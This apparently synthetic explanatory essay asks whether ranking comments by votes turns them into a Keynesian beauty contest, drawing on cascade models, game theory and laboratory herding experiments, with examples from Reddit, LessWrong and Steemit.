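# Does ranking comments by votes turn a comment section into a Keynesian beauty contest?

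## What the claim says and how voting ranks comments

In a Keynesian beauty contest, players win by choosing what the other players choose, whatever they themselves prefer. The economist John Maynard Keynes described it in 1936 to explain how professional investors behave. The claim is that when forums and review sites rank comments by votes, readers likewise vote for the comments they expect others to vote for, and the ranking stops reflecting what readers think of the comments.

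Keynes, in *The general theory of employment, interest and money*, took the image from newspaper competitions. Entrants picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the entrant whose choice came nearest to the average preference of all entrants. An entrant is therefore more likely to win by picking the faces that others will like than by picking six personal favourites. But the others can work this out too, so a careful player has to guess what they will guess. Keynes called this the third degree and believed that some people went on to the fourth, the fifth and beyond. Because each entrant's result depends on what the others choose, the contest is a game in the technical sense, as Brown University's course notes *Beauty Contests* (2025) explain. This also makes the contest a poor way for a newspaper to learn which faces its readers admire.

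In 2011 the American radio programme *Planet Money* tried something similar with three animal videos. It asked one group of listeners which animal was cutest and another group which animal most people would find cutest. Half of the first group chose a kitten, and 76% of the second group did. Guessing what others would choose increased the kitten's lead but probably didn't change the winner.

Keynes attributed such behaviour to the way the market is organised, not to foolishness. He argued that it makes no sense for an investor to pay 25 for a share he believes is worth 30 if he also believes the market will value it at 20 in three months. Other people's opinions are worth money to an investor. Anyone who applies the contest to comments therefore has to say what a voter on a forum stands to win.

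### From a new comment to the top of the page

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, described how the discussion site Reddit handled votes in 2013 and 2014. Registered users could vote once on each comment, up or down. A comment's score was its up votes minus its down votes, and the site could sort comments by score. It ranked each comment only against others that replied to the same post or comment, so a reply still appeared below the comment it answered even if the reply had a much higher score. Reddit displayed 200 comments by default, although popular posts often drew thousands.

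LessWrong, a forum that began in 2008 with a copy of Reddit's code, kept the same basic scheme when its team rebuilt the site in 2017. Max Harms explained in *Improving on the Karma System* (2021) that a comment's score, called karma, starts around zero and that the site minimises comments whose scores fall too low. An early default hid anything below −4, according to *Positivist's guide to voting*. Votes also raise or lower the author's own karma total, which carries some privileges. At one time an author needed 20 points to publish an article, and by 2021 an ordinary vote from a user with at least 1,000 points counted double.

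An imaginary comment arrives late on a Reddit-style page that already has 600 others. It has no votes and falls outside the 200 shown by default, so only people who open the full list or sort by newest see it. Three of them like it and vote it up, which lifts it past hundreds of comments with no votes and into the default 200. Ordinary visitors then see it, along with its score of 3. Some vote it up, and it climbs again as its score reaches 40. By evening it is first on the page with 900 points.

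The first of those voters had no earlier vote to follow. Nearly everyone after that saw the comment because of where earlier votes had ranked it, and could see its score before voting. If the first few readers had disliked it, most of the later voters would never have seen it. The comment's author received all the points, and voters got nothing for picking a comment that became popular.

### One argument, two propositions

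The beauty-contest argument contains two claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that people vote on their expectations of others, and the second is that this makes the order of comments worse. "Worse" here means further from readers' independent judgements, those made without seeing scores, rank or other people's votes.

Voters are sincere when they vote on their own assessment of a comment. In a beauty contest, they instead try to match how others will vote, because matching brings some reward. Sincere voters may still assess different things. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), a study of a Reddit forum for unpopular views, describes users who generally vote up what they want to see more of. Some did not know the forum's own voting rule and brought with them the habit of voting for what they agreed with. They voted sincerely, but not by the criterion the forum had set.

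Either of the two propositions can be true without the other. If voters guess other people's tastes correctly, beauty-contest votes may produce the same order as sincere ones, as probably happened with the kitten. A ranking can also be wrong when every vote is sincere, if hardly anyone sees the best comment.

*A "Game of Like"* (2023) refers to Keynes by name, but its players are deciding what to share on a social network. In the model, a player who wants likes, and expects the others to want them too, does at least as well by sharing what most players think the majority likes as by following personal taste, and sometimes does better. This advantage could disappear if players lose something by sharing things they dislike. Because the likes go to the person who shares, the game fits people who write comments better than people who vote on them.

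Users of Steemit, a social network that pays them in cryptocurrency, applied the reasoning to voting itself. Voters there earned more if they backed a post before it became popular. In *Curation Rewards and Voting Incentive* (2016), Dan Larimer, one of the network's creators, wrote that most voting bots ignored the content and tried to predict what other bots and voters would do. Larimer thought such guesswork was unlikely to take over completely, because ordinary users' votes would shift the results back towards quality. One reply objected that the payments already encouraged people to vote for what would become popular rather than what was good. Another considered Reddit healthier because voters there "speak with their heart not with their pocket".

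Complaints about forums that pay nothing are different. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* (2026), the LessWrong user TurnTrout argued that the site makes it hard for readers to form their own opinion by showing a comment's score above its text, and that karma therefore becomes less closely related to the comment's value. This is the proposition about rankings, but the cause TurnTrout gives doesn't require readers to want to match anyone. Harms suspected that people tend to support whatever is already popular, but was less confident that this holds on a site with so many contrarians.

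An old objection to the analogy concerns voters' incentives. In *Information cascades*, Johnicholas (2009) asked how a rational reader should vote after seeing other votes. One reply was that other people's opinions should count only if a vote were a bet, with some advantage to betting correctly. Another was that voters gain and lose nothing by being accurate, apart from the satisfaction of having helped. This seems to be the weakest part of the analogy, because Keynes's entrants wanted a prize and it is hard to find one on an ordinary forum.

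### Why a vote may agree with the votes before it

Herding is the observed pattern of later votes agreeing with earlier ones, whatever the cause. The most ordinary cause is shared taste. If four readers in five like a comment, the tenth vote will probably agree with most of the first nine, even if no voter has seen anyone else's vote.

The exposure effect doesn't depend on changing readers' opinions either. A highly ranked comment gets more votes because more people see it. If one in ten people who see a comment vote it up, a copy seen by 2,000 readers will get about 200 votes, while an identical copy seen by 50 will get about 5. Scores can have the same effect even when comments aren't sorted, because readers use them to decide what to read. One participant in the discussion of TurnTrout's post reported reading perhaps a tenth of what they scroll past.

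In an information cascade, voters set aside their own judgement because earlier votes seem better evidence of quality. They get no reward for matching those votes. Johnicholas gives an example in which 60% of posts are good, each reader's private judgement is wrong one time in five, and readers try to vote accurately. The odds that a post is good start at 6 to 4. A reader's favourable judgement multiplies those odds by four, and an unfavourable one divides them by four.

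- The first reader likes the post, reaches odds of 6 to 1, and votes up.
- The second reader dislikes it. But the first vote is evidence exactly as strong as the second reader's own judgement, so the two cancel, the odds return to 6 to 4, and the second reader votes up as well.
- The third reader can work out that the second would have voted up in any case, and so learns nothing from that vote. The third reader is in the same position as the second and votes up too, and so does everybody afterwards.

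By the same arithmetic, a lead of two down votes makes every later voter vote down. About 24 in every 100 bad posts end up with an endless run of up votes, and about 5 in every 100 good posts with an endless run of down votes. If everyone had voted their own judgement, four-fifths of the votes on a bad post would have been down votes, and a large enough crowd would almost never have been wrong. So a ranking can be badly distorted even when voters have no interest in conforming.

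It is less clear whether real voters behave like this. The reader who told Johnicholas that voters gain and lose nothing by being accurate also contrasted voting with choosing between two restaurants. A diner wants the better meal and so has good reason to follow the crowd, but a voter has no such stake and can report a private opinion. The cascade arises only if people use their votes to give a final verdict on quality after weighing everyone else's. TurnTrout has a similar worry about scores displayed above the text, but in that case the score influences how people read a comment before they form a private judgement, without any deliberate weighing.

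Cascades and exposure are easy to confuse in practice. *Upvotes and downvotes on Reddit and information cascades* (2024), a Stanford course blog, describes a scientist whom Reddit banned in 2014 for using five accounts to upvote the scientist's own contributions and downvote other people's. The blog attributes the power of five early votes to cascades, but those votes would also have moved the comments up the page, where more people would see them.

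The same ambiguity came up under Johnicholas's post. One user listed the scores of recent LessWrong posts as 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 14, 19 and 23, and thought the two clusters looked something like a cascade. Another answered that many people read from the highest score down until they get bored. Good posts would then rise quickly, while bad ones would sink to around zero and stay there, because people stop reading before they reach them. That would explain why no post had a score of −23. Eight scores are too few to show which explanation is right, but the second does not require voters to defer to one another.

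Some people may like siding with the crowd. Such a voter enjoys being among the many who approved, or feels uneasy about being the one who did not, and will vote up a comment they privately think mediocre. Voters may also receive an outside reward for matching, such as Steemit's payments. Only the liking and the outside reward make matching the voter's aim, so only they turn voting into Keynes's game. With shared taste and exposure, agreement is a by-product of sincere voting. A cascade voter wants to be right and would vote against the crowd on better evidence.

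### Voting towards a target

Some voters practise target voting, which means voting up or down to move a comment's score towards the total they think it deserves. Someone who thinks a comment is worth 10 points votes it up at 4 and down at 25, even if their opinion of it hasn't changed. In 2009, one of Johnicholas's readers asked whether to vote down a marginally good post because its score was well above those of better posts. A participant in the discussion of TurnTrout's proposals described "rescuing" posts and comments that had received undeserved down votes by giving them a strong up vote, then often withdrawing it once other people had voted them up.

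A target voter pays close attention to other people's votes but considers where the score should end, while a beauty-contest voter predicts where it will end. Target voting also changes what a score means, because if every voter had the same target of 10, the score would stop at 10 whether fifty or five thousand people had read the comment.

These motives can all produce similar vote counts, so it helps to ask how the votes would differ if a site changed one thing at a time.

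| Reason for the vote | Site hides scores but keeps the order | Site shuffles the order but shows scores | Site stops rewarding matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | Votes still agree | Votes still agree | No change |
| Exposure effect | Top comments still collect more votes | Shrinks, though readers may still skip low scores | No change |
| Information cascade | Weakens, as rank is the only evidence left | Continues | No change |
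| Liking to side with the crowd | Weakens, as only rank gives the crowd away | Continues | No change |
| Reward for matching | Voters guess from rank, author and topic | Continues | Disappears |
| Target voting | Stops or becomes guesswork | Continues, with or against the crowd | No change |

Information cascades and the liking for the crowd have identical rows, so none of these changes would tell them apart. Asking voters privately whether they think the comment is good might, because a voter in a cascade has come to believe it is, while one who likes voting with the crowd may not. Several experimenters have planted votes at random on live sites, which rules out shared taste as the explanation for any effect. But if the site sorts by score, a planted vote can also move the comment, so exposure could still be the cause.

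## The game when voters gain by matching the crowd

Voters may gain from matching the crowd because they enjoy being in the majority or because they are paid for it. In the simplest version of the game, a voter gains v by voting sincerely and b if their vote matches the majority's. Suppose a reader dislikes a comment but believes, with probability p, that most of the votes on it will be up votes. So many people are voting that one vote won't change which side has the majority.

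If this reader votes up, they can expect to gain bp. If they vote down, they gain v for certain, and also b if the majority turns out to be down, which comes to v + b(1 − p). Voting up is better when

b(2p − 1) > v.

With v = 1 and b = 2, the reader votes up if p is above 0.75. At p = 0.9, an up vote is worth 1.8 and a down vote 1.2.

When b is less than v, sincere voting is dominant, meaning that it is the best choice whatever anyone else does. Even a reader who dislikes the comment but is certain of an up majority gains v by voting down and only b by voting up. The matching weight w is b/(b + v), so this applies to every voter whose w is below one half. A voter with a higher w votes against their own view once p passes 1/(2w), which is 83% at w = 0.6 and 56% at w = 0.9.

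Displayed scores affect p. A reader may have little idea how others will vote on a comment with no votes, but can be nearly sure once it shows 40 points. The condition then reduces to b > v. A visible score makes it easy to match the crowd, but doesn't give anyone a reason to want to.

### What b could be when votes are anonymous and unpaid

Glenski and Weninger estimated that very few of the people who visit social media sites each day vote on what they view. If voting were very rewarding, more people would presumably do it, so v and b are probably both small. Their size tells us little about whether the condition holds, because it depends on their ratio. A voter who gets a tiny satisfaction from honesty and twice as much from siding with the crowd behaves exactly like one with v = 1 and b = 2.

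The effort of voting also affects who votes, since readers can scroll on instead. Suppose v = 1, b = 0.5 and p = 0.9. A reader who likes the comment expects 1.45 from an up vote, and one who dislikes it expects 1.05 from a down vote. If voting takes effort worth 1.2, only the first reader votes. Every vote is sincere, but readers look more united than they are because those who dislike the comment don't vote. So b could distort the totals even when it is too small to make anyone vote insincerely.

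Voters might get b from protecting their public image or from avoiding the unhappiness of discovering that most of their friends voted differently. *Sequential Voting with Externalities* (Alon, Babaioff and colleagues, 2012) describes both motives, but it models networks that show who voted for what. An anonymous voter can't gain or lose a reputation, so b would have to come from private feelings.

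Some evidence suggests that such feelings exist. *What Motivates Bandwagon Voting Behavior* (Morton and Ou, 2014) used laboratory elections to separate the pleasure of backing a winner from the wish to help the majority. In some elections one group of supporters was larger. In others the groups were equal but the voting rule favoured one option, so a voter could back the likely winner without helping a majority. Some people did so, mainly when their votes were private and they knew the results of earlier elections. When votes were public, this behaviour disappeared, and people more often switched their votes in ways that could have been meant to help the majority.

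Real elections show a similar pattern. In *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, Pons, Granzier and Tricaud (2023) studied two-round elections in which candidates had nearly tied in the first round. Coming first helped candidates in the second round even when only two remained and supporters had no need to agree on whom to drop. Pons and his coauthors attributed part of the general effect of rankings to a desire to vote for the winner. *Rankings Matter Even When They Shouldn’t*, by Pons, found that French candidates who barely came first were 5.8 percentage points more likely to win than those who barely came second.

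It is hard to know how much of this carries over to comments. An election has a declared winner and people talk about it for weeks, but someone who votes on a comment may never look at it again. A small b seems plausible on an ordinary forum, but assuming that b is larger than v for most voters is a much stronger claim, and neither study measured whether it holds.

Wanting to help the majority is different from wanting to match it. A reader may vote up a beginner's explanation that bores them because they are confident that others will find it useful. That vote depends on an expectation about other people, but the reader is trying to judge those people's tastes correctly and would gain nothing from matching a majority that was only following the crowd.

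### Why matching alone doesn't favour good comments

When voters care only about matching (v = 0), everyone voting up is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing their own vote. Everyone voting down is another. Voters could also all vote up only when the author is well known, or only when the comment is longer than 200 words. Any shared rule is an equilibrium if it depends on something all the voters can see, and most such rules don't require anyone to read the comment.

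These equilibria still exist when voters care somewhat about sincerity. With v = 1 and b = 2, a reader who likes a comment but is certain that everyone else will vote it down gains 2 by joining them and 1 by voting sincerely. Alon and colleagues point out that when voters choose between options A and B, everyone voting B can be an equilibrium even if every voter prefers A.

Sincere voting can be an equilibrium too, because a reader's own reaction is evidence about how other readers will react. Suppose half of all comments appeal to 80% of readers and the other half to 20%, and nobody can tell in advance which kind a comment is. A reader who dislikes a comment should conclude that there is an 80% chance it is the unpopular kind. If others vote sincerely, a down vote is also the best way to match them.

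This depends on how much readers think they know beforehand. If nine comments in ten are of the popular kind, a reader who dislikes one should still think there is a 69% chance that most people like it. A reader who cares only about matching will then vote it up. A reader with v = 1 and b = 2 would need a 75% chance to do so, and still votes it down. The strong reputation of an author or a forum can thus lead readers to vote against their own opinion, as a visible score can.

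Economists often study Keynes's contest through a different game. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to choose numbers from 0 to 100. In some sessions the prize, 20 Deutschmarks or about $13, went to whoever chose the number closest to two-thirds of the average. The average can't exceed 100, so there is no point in guessing more than 67. If nobody guesses more than 67, there is no point in guessing more than 44, and so on down to zero, which is the only equilibrium.

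Nobody chose zero in the first round of those sessions, and the mean choice was 36.73. Almost half of the choices fell near 33 or 22. A player arrives at 33 by assuming others will average 50, and at 22 by assuming others will choose 33. The typical choice fell over four rounds, but Nagel found no sign that players were reasoning more steps ahead.

If players aim to guess the average itself, everyone choosing 7 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 93, because no step in the reasoning pushes the number down. Nagel noted that Keynes's own contest is of this type, and that an experimenter couldn't use it to tell how many steps ahead people think. Voting on comments is also of this type. A reader who thinks most people like a comment votes it up, and so does a reader who thinks everyone else reasons this way. Thinking further ahead doesn't change the vote as long as readers agree about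 what most people like, and it doesn't have to lead to any single outcome.

### Graded opinions and a public signal

Voters on a forum don't agree about what most people like. Each forms their own impression of a comment, and all of them can see the same score. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed a game with this structure, although their subject was central banks and financial markets. Each person can report any number. They incur one loss if their report is far from the truth and another if it is far from other people's reports, and w is the weight on the second loss.

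Everyone sees one public signal of the truth, such as a score, and each person also gets a private signal, such as their own reading. Both contain random errors. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, so a precise signal is one that is usually close. If the public signal has precision α and the private ones have precision β, then in equilibrium everybody gives the public signal a weight of

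α / (α + (1 − w)β)

and gives the rest to their own. Say that α = β = 1, the public signal puts a comment at 2, and the private signals average 8.

| Matching weight w | Weight on the public signal | Mean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 83% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 2.3 |

To see where these numbers come from, suppose a reader's private signal is 8 and the public signal is 2. The reader averages the two and estimates the comment's quality at 5, so they should also expect other people's private signals to average 5. Others will average their own signals with the public 2, so the reader expects their estimates to average 3.5. By the same reasoning, the reader expects others to predict an average estimate of 2.75. Each further step moves closer to 2, because the public signal is the only thing that everyone knows everyone has seen. Keynes's third and fourth degrees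 do make a difference in this game, and a higher w gives the later steps more weight.

Unlike the up-or-down vote, this game has only one equilibrium as long as w is below 1, because part of the payoff then depends on the truth. If people at w = 0.8 came to expect reports 10 points higher, each would raise their own by only 8. Expecting that, they would raise them by only 6.4 instead, and so on until the increase disappeared.

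Matching can also change the order of comments. The comment above, A, has private signals that average 8. A second comment, B, has a public signal of 3 and private signals that average 6, so readers' own impressions favor A. At w = 0, A's mean report is 5 and B's is 4.5, so A ranks first. At w = 0.8, A's mean report falls to 3 and B's to 3.5, which puts B first.

In the first row of the table, readers have no wish to match anyone, but their mean report is 5 even though their own impressions average 8. They are sensibly using the score as evidence, as voters in an information cascade do. In the third row, where they also want to match the crowd, the mean report is 3. Using the score as evidence therefore accounts for 3 of the 5 points lost, and matching accounts for the other 2.

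The public signal should get less weight in a ranking than in one reader's own judgment. In a large crowd, errors in private signals tend to cancel out, but an error in the public signal affects everyone and stays in the average. Morris and Shin worked out the weights that make the average report most accurate. With 100 readers and equally precise public and private signals, the public signal should get about 1% of the weight. Readers who care only about their own accuracy give it 50%.

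Morris and Shin admitted that this relies on private errors being independent. If most readers make the same plausible mistake, averaging won't remove it, and outside evidence should get more weight.

They are better known for showing that a more precise public signal can do harm. When w is above 0.5 and the public signal is poor compared with the private ones, improving it makes a typical report less accurate, because people rely on it more than its quality justifies. The condition is fairly narrow. At w = 0.8, the public signal's precision has to be below 12% of the private signals', and harm never occurs above 12.5%, whatever the value of w. But these limits apply to the error in individual reports, and a ranking built on the average report is easier to damage.

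### When everyone knows the average opinion

Matching does harm here because people are unsure what others think. Suppose instead that readers have different tastes and everyone knows the average opinion, T. Each reader reports a mixture of their own opinion, with weight 1 − w, and the average report they expect, with weight w. If M is the average report, then M = (1 − w)T + wM, so M = T for any w below 1.

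For instance, three readers who rate a comment 2, 6 and 10 would report 5.2, 6 and 6.8 at w = 0.8. The spread shrinks to a fifth of its original size, but the mean is still 6. A site that ranked comments by mean report would put them in the right order, even though every reader weighted their report towards the crowd.

Matching the crowd does more harm with up and down votes. If everyone knows that 60% of readers like one comment and 90% like another, and b is greater than v, then both comments get only up votes. The majority is right about each comment, but the votes no longer show which one more readers like. The scores differ only because of how many people happened to see each comment, so the exposure effect decides the order. Only the winner mattered in the *Planet Money* contest, where the kitten's lead grew, but ranking comments also requires knowing the margins.

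### Voters who want the better side to win

Real voters who like being in the majority may also care about the result. Callander (2008), in *Majority rule when voters like to win*, studied elections in which everyone votes at once and wants both to elect the better candidate and to have voted for the winner. Without the desire to have voted for the winner, only one equilibrium has votes that respond to what voters know. Adding that desire creates many such equilibria, and most of them make poor use of voters' information. In some, the voters' information leads them to elect the worse candidate.

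The earlier example with two kinds of comments can produce something similar. Suppose that readers have come to vote down what they like and vote up what they dislike. Someone who likes a comment thinks there is an 80% chance that most others like it too and will therefore vote it down. With v = 1 and b = 2, b(2p − 1) is 1.2, which is more than v, so this reader also votes it down. The popular comments get four down votes for every up vote, and no reader gains by being the only one to stop voting this way. Nobody would expect a whole site to end up like this, given what the arrows mean. The example shows only that the wish to match doesn't by itself favor quality, so something else has to connect the two, such as shared habits or a large v.

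Callander also found that in the best equilibria for large electorates, the better candidate almost certainly wins if neither starts as a clear favourite, but voters can't pool their information effectively if there is a front-runner. Garro's *Conformity Voting and the Value of Public Information* adds public and private signals, like those in Morris and Shin's model, to an election with voters of this kind. More precise public information hurt the better candidate's chances when voters' private information was good enough.

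People vote on comments one after another, so bandwagons can form. In *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting*, Callander (2007) found an equilibrium in which a bandwagon is certain to start eventually. It may start later than a typical cascade, which begins after the first vote or two, because each voter still has some chance of affecting the result.

Alon and colleagues leave quality out of their model. Their voters have private tastes, equally likely to favour either option, and voting ends when one side leads by a fixed number of votes. Suppose a voter gets 10 for backing a favourite that wins, 3 for backing a winner they didn't want and 1 for backing the loser. If the other side leads by three, voting for the favourite gives it a one-in-four chance of winning. That vote is worth 3.25 on average, more than the certain 3 from backing the leader, so the voter backs the favourite.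 At a lead of four, the chance falls to one in eight and the average to about 2.1, so the voter backs the leader, as does everyone afterwards. This herding starts at a lead of four whether the lead needed to win is 20 votes or 20,000, so waiting for more votes adds no information.

Alon and colleagues showed that hiding the votes until the end can make matters worse. Suppose three voters each have a 60% chance of preferring B, and the payoff for backing an unwanted winner rises from 3 to 9. If they can't see each other's votes, someone who prefers A does better by voting for B, which is more likely to win. In their best equilibrium all three vote B, which agrees with what most of them want 65% of the time. If the votes are visible, the first voter votes sincerely and the others copy. That outcome agrees with the majority's wishes 76% of the time, because it reflects at least one voter's real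 preference. The example depends on a strong desire to match and a prior lean towards one side.

### Following a majority that isn't there

The voters in Callander's model and in that of Alon and colleagues understand the game they are in. Neill (2005), in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, assumes people are more naive. They want to choose what most others prefer, and they take each earlier choice as a true sign of what that person prefers, overlooking that the person may have been following others too.

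Neill's rule for each person is close to the binary condition above. Someone goes against their own taste only if the benefit of agreeing, multiplied by the majority's observed lead, is greater than the strength of that taste. In the simplest case, some people follow any majority they see, and the rest ignore it. In Neill's example, 75% of people prefer Coke to Pepsi, and everyone chooses in turn after seeing the totals so far.

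| Share who follow the majority | Chance that most end up drinking Pepsi | Share drinking Pepsi if so |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23% | 85% |
| 40% | 6.9% | 55% |
| 20% | 0% | – |

In the first row, once Pepsi is ahead, only people who prefer Coke and ignore the majority still choose Coke. They are 15% of the total, so Pepsi's lead usually grows. Most of the 85% who choose Pepsi would rather have Coke and believe they are in the minority.

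More generally, the less popular option can win permanently only if people who prefer the popular option and ignore the crowd make up less than half of all voters. With a 75% majority, more than a third of voters must follow the crowd for this to be possible. With a 60% majority, just over one in six is enough. If forum voters behave like this, following the crowd could misrank comments that divide readers but is fairly unlikely to misrank those that clearly appeal to most of them. Even with 80% followers, the more popular drink wins about three times in four, though by an exaggerated margin.

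When 40% of people are followers, convincing everyone beforehand that Pepsi is the popular choice raises the chance of a Pepsi majority from 6.9% to 21%. Convincing only the first person raises it to 14%, which gives some idea of how much a friend's early vote might help a commenter.

This result depends on the running total. When Neill let each person see only the choice immediately before theirs, the share choosing Coke settled at the true 75%, unless everyone was a follower. Mistakes didn't build up, because whenever someone chose independently, the next person saw only that choice. A forum score, by contrast, carries every past vote forward.

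### The opposite game

Target voters also watch the total, but it has the opposite effect on them. Suppose a voter thinks a comment deserves a score of T and dislikes errors in proportion to their square. The score is now s, and the voter expects later votes to add n. They should vote up if s + n is more than half a point below T, vote down if it is more than half a point above T, and otherwise not vote.

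A voter now has less reason to vote up the more up votes they expect from others. If their target for a comment is 10 points and its current score is 4, they vote up when they expect three more points from others. They vote down when they expect twelve more, even though they like the comment and its score is still below the target. A beauty-contest voter who expected twelve more points would be even more eager to vote up.

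Economists call actions strategic complements when people want to do more of them as others do more, and strategic substitutes when people want to do less. Morris and Shin also solved a version of their game with substitutes, in which people lean towards their private signals in order to differ from the rest. If the public and private signals are equally precise and the push away from the crowd is as strong as the pull towards it at w = 0.8, the public signal gets 36% of the weight instead of 83%.

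If voters only react to the current score, target voting also corrects mistakes. If a third of readers think a comment deserves 5 points, a third 10 and a third 30, at least two-thirds of arriving voters push the score up when it is below 10, and at least two-thirds push it down when it is above 10. The score hovers around 10, the median target, and a few fake votes at the start make no lasting difference. Given enough voters, the ranking would reflect what readers think comments deserve, so paying attention to other people's votes doesn't in itself distort it.

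### Does the argument work without a reward?

If b, the reward for matching the crowd, is zero, the condition for voting against one's own view becomes 0 > v, which is false for anyone who gets even slight satisfaction from voting sincerely. Dissenters also no longer have more reason than others to stay silent, since both sides gain the same from voting. People for whom v is also zero have no reason to vote one way or the other, and little reason to vote at all. The beauty contest therefore fails as an argument about incentives unless voters gain something from matching, though that can be as slight as a pleasant feeling if v is smaller still.

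Callander (2002), in *Voting and Electoral Competition*, concluded that bandwagons begin only if voters want to back the winner as well as choose the better candidate. But Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with Collective Preferences*, found herds in a model without any reward for conformity. Their voters want everyone to choose correctly, and in one equilibrium they enter an ordinary information cascade.

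These games have more than one equilibrium, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Dekel and Piccione showed in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* that when two options are on an equal footing, informative ways of voting that are equilibria when everyone votes at once are also equilibria when people vote in turn. Voters who only want the right result can therefore ignore the earlier votes or follow them, and we can't tell from theory which they will do.

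When there are more than two options, expectations can also matter even if voters gain nothing from matching the crowd. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, discusses a New York election in which about 3.6 million liberal voters were divided between two candidates, Ottinger and Goodell. To defeat Buckley, whom they all disliked, 63.5% of them had to back the same one. A Goodell supporter who expected Ottinger to do better therefore had a good reason to switch, which was to stop Buckley. The liberal vote remained too divided, and Buckley won. Readers who want to keep a bad comment off the top of the page are in a similar position, except that a forum lets them upvote more than one of its rivals.

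## Laboratory experiments on following others and on pay for conformity

Theory leaves open whether voters who gain nothing by agreeing will follow one another. Economists have tested this by giving people private signals, letting them guess in turn and varying what they earn. In the standard experiment, a random draw picks one of two equally likely states, which here stand for a good comment and a bad one. Each person sees a private signal that is right two times in three, then votes on which state was drawn. Everyone after them can see the vote.

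Suppose the first two people vote up and the third gets a down signal. The odds that the comment is good start at 1 to 1, and each up signal doubles them and each down signal halves them. If the first two votes reflect two up signals, the odds are 4 to 1 before the third person considers their own signal and 2 to 1 after. An up vote is then right with probability 2/3, so the third person should vote up despite the down signal, and so should everyone after them.

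But the second person may have had a down signal, which would exactly cancel the first vote. If people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, the third person's probability falls to 56%, which still favours voting up.

This experiment isn't a beauty contest, because nobody in it earns more by agreeing with others. If people follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced, a cascade starts once either side leads by two votes. One in five of these cascades settles on the wrong answer, however many people vote.

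Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) were the first to test cascades in a laboratory, using groups of six. Participants followed a cascade against their own signals 73% of the time, according to a review of such experiments in *Herding with and without Payoff Externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2004).

### Paying for accuracy, for a correct majority and for agreement

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, kept the private signals and the public sequence but changed what people were paid for, using groups of ten. The last column below is calculated from the model, with ties counted as half right.

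| What earned money | What Hung and Plott observed | Chance that most of the group is right, in theory |
|---|---|---|
| A correct guess of one's own | Cascades, as in Anderson and Holt's experiment | 79% |
| A correct majority | Far fewer cascades | 86% if everyone reports their own signal |
| Matching the majority, with less for being right | Substantial cascades | 67% if everyone copies the first person |

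When people earned money for their own accuracy, their choices scored 77% on one measure of agreement with cascade theory, according to the review by Drehmann and colleagues.

Paying people for a correct majority changes which vote is best for the third person. Suppose that in a group of five, the first two have voted up, the third has a down signal, and the last two will vote their own signals. If the third person votes up, up has already won, and the group has a 67% chance of being right. A down vote is probably wrong, but it passes on the third person's information and lets the last two overturn the early lead, which raises the group's chance of being right to 74%.

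A reward for individual success can easily outweigh this incentive. *Information Cascades, Revisited* (The Noisy Channel, 2012) considers a reward split evenly between individual and group success, and concludes that the third person would still follow the first two. In the group of five, a down vote raises the group's chance of being right by 7 percentage points but cuts the voter's own chance from 67% to 33%.

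No forum checks whether each vote was correct, and most don't reward agreement. A reader who votes to get good comments near the top has roughly the same incentive as a participant paid when the majority is correct. Someone with that incentive should vote their own judgement, and Hung and Plott's participants did move in that direction. This is fairly encouraging for vote rankings, at least where voters care about the ranking.

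Cascades appeared both when people earned money for matching others and when they earned it only for being right. Someone who saw only the sequence of guesses would have trouble telling which group produced it.

New evidence might distinguish a cascade from pressure to conform. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Tamuz, in a review of thirty years of research, describe cascades as fragile, whereas pressure to conform stabilises behaviour. In the example above, fifty more up votes after the first two would leave the odds at 4 to 1, because those votes add no information. A reader with a down signal who then learned of two more down signals would reach odds of 1 to 2 and vote down. A reader who cared only about matching others would keep voting up until they expected most others to change too.

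### Larger groups and larger rewards for matching

Drehmann and colleagues ran an online experiment with more than 6,000 participants. Most groups had 20 members. They took turns choosing between options A and B, each after receiving a private tip that was right 60% of the time. Before anyone saw a tip, A had a 55% chance of being correct. A correct choice earned 10 points, and each point was a ticket in a lottery for prizes of 1,000 euros. In 18 groups, people also earned either 0.4 points or 1 point for every other member who made the same choice.

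A run is an unbroken series of identical choices, so fewer runs mean longer ones. The last two columns show the correlation between the early leader and the final leader, where 1 is perfect.

| Payment | Runs per group | Leader after 2 choices | Leader after 5 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 9.8 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy and 0.4 points per match | 8.6 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy and 1 point per match | 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

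Paying for agreement therefore had the effect that the beauty-contest argument predicts. With the larger reward, the first two people largely determined what the other 18 did. Only six groups played for that reward, but the difference is large.

These groups also settled on different conventions, as expected in a game with several equilibria. In three of the six, nearly everyone copied the first person. In a fourth, they either did that or simply chose A, and their choices are consistent with both. A fifth group seems to have chosen the opposite of whatever the first person chose. Once everyone expects this, the people who come later still match one another.

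The reward for matching was large compared with what people gave up to earn it. Someone whose tip favoured B had only a 55% chance of being right if they chose B, so they lost about 1 point on average by switching to A. Two extra matches, at 1 point each, more than made up for this. A reader who dislikes a comment usually has a much firmer opinion than that, and nobody offers them points for abandoning it.

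In another 26 groups, participants earned 0.4 points only for matching people who chose later. To earn these extra points, they had to predict what others would do, much as Steemit users are paid for backing a post before it becomes popular. Yet these groups averaged 9.6 runs, close to the 9.8 in groups paid only for accuracy, and the final margins didn't differ significantly. Early leads did predict final ones better, with a correlation of 0.71 after five choices. Drehmann and colleagues concluded that people mostly reacted to earlier choices and gave little thought to later ones. If forum voters are similar, even those who want to match others may look at the current score and do little of the forecasting Keynes described.

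### How readily people follow

In the groups that Drehmann and colleagues paid only for accuracy, people went against their own tip to follow others in only 34% of the cases where they should have according to the theory. In a separate sample of management consultants, the figure was 16%. Showing participants everyone's earlier tips as well as their choices raised the 34% figure only to 41%, so distrust of earlier participants can't be the whole explanation.

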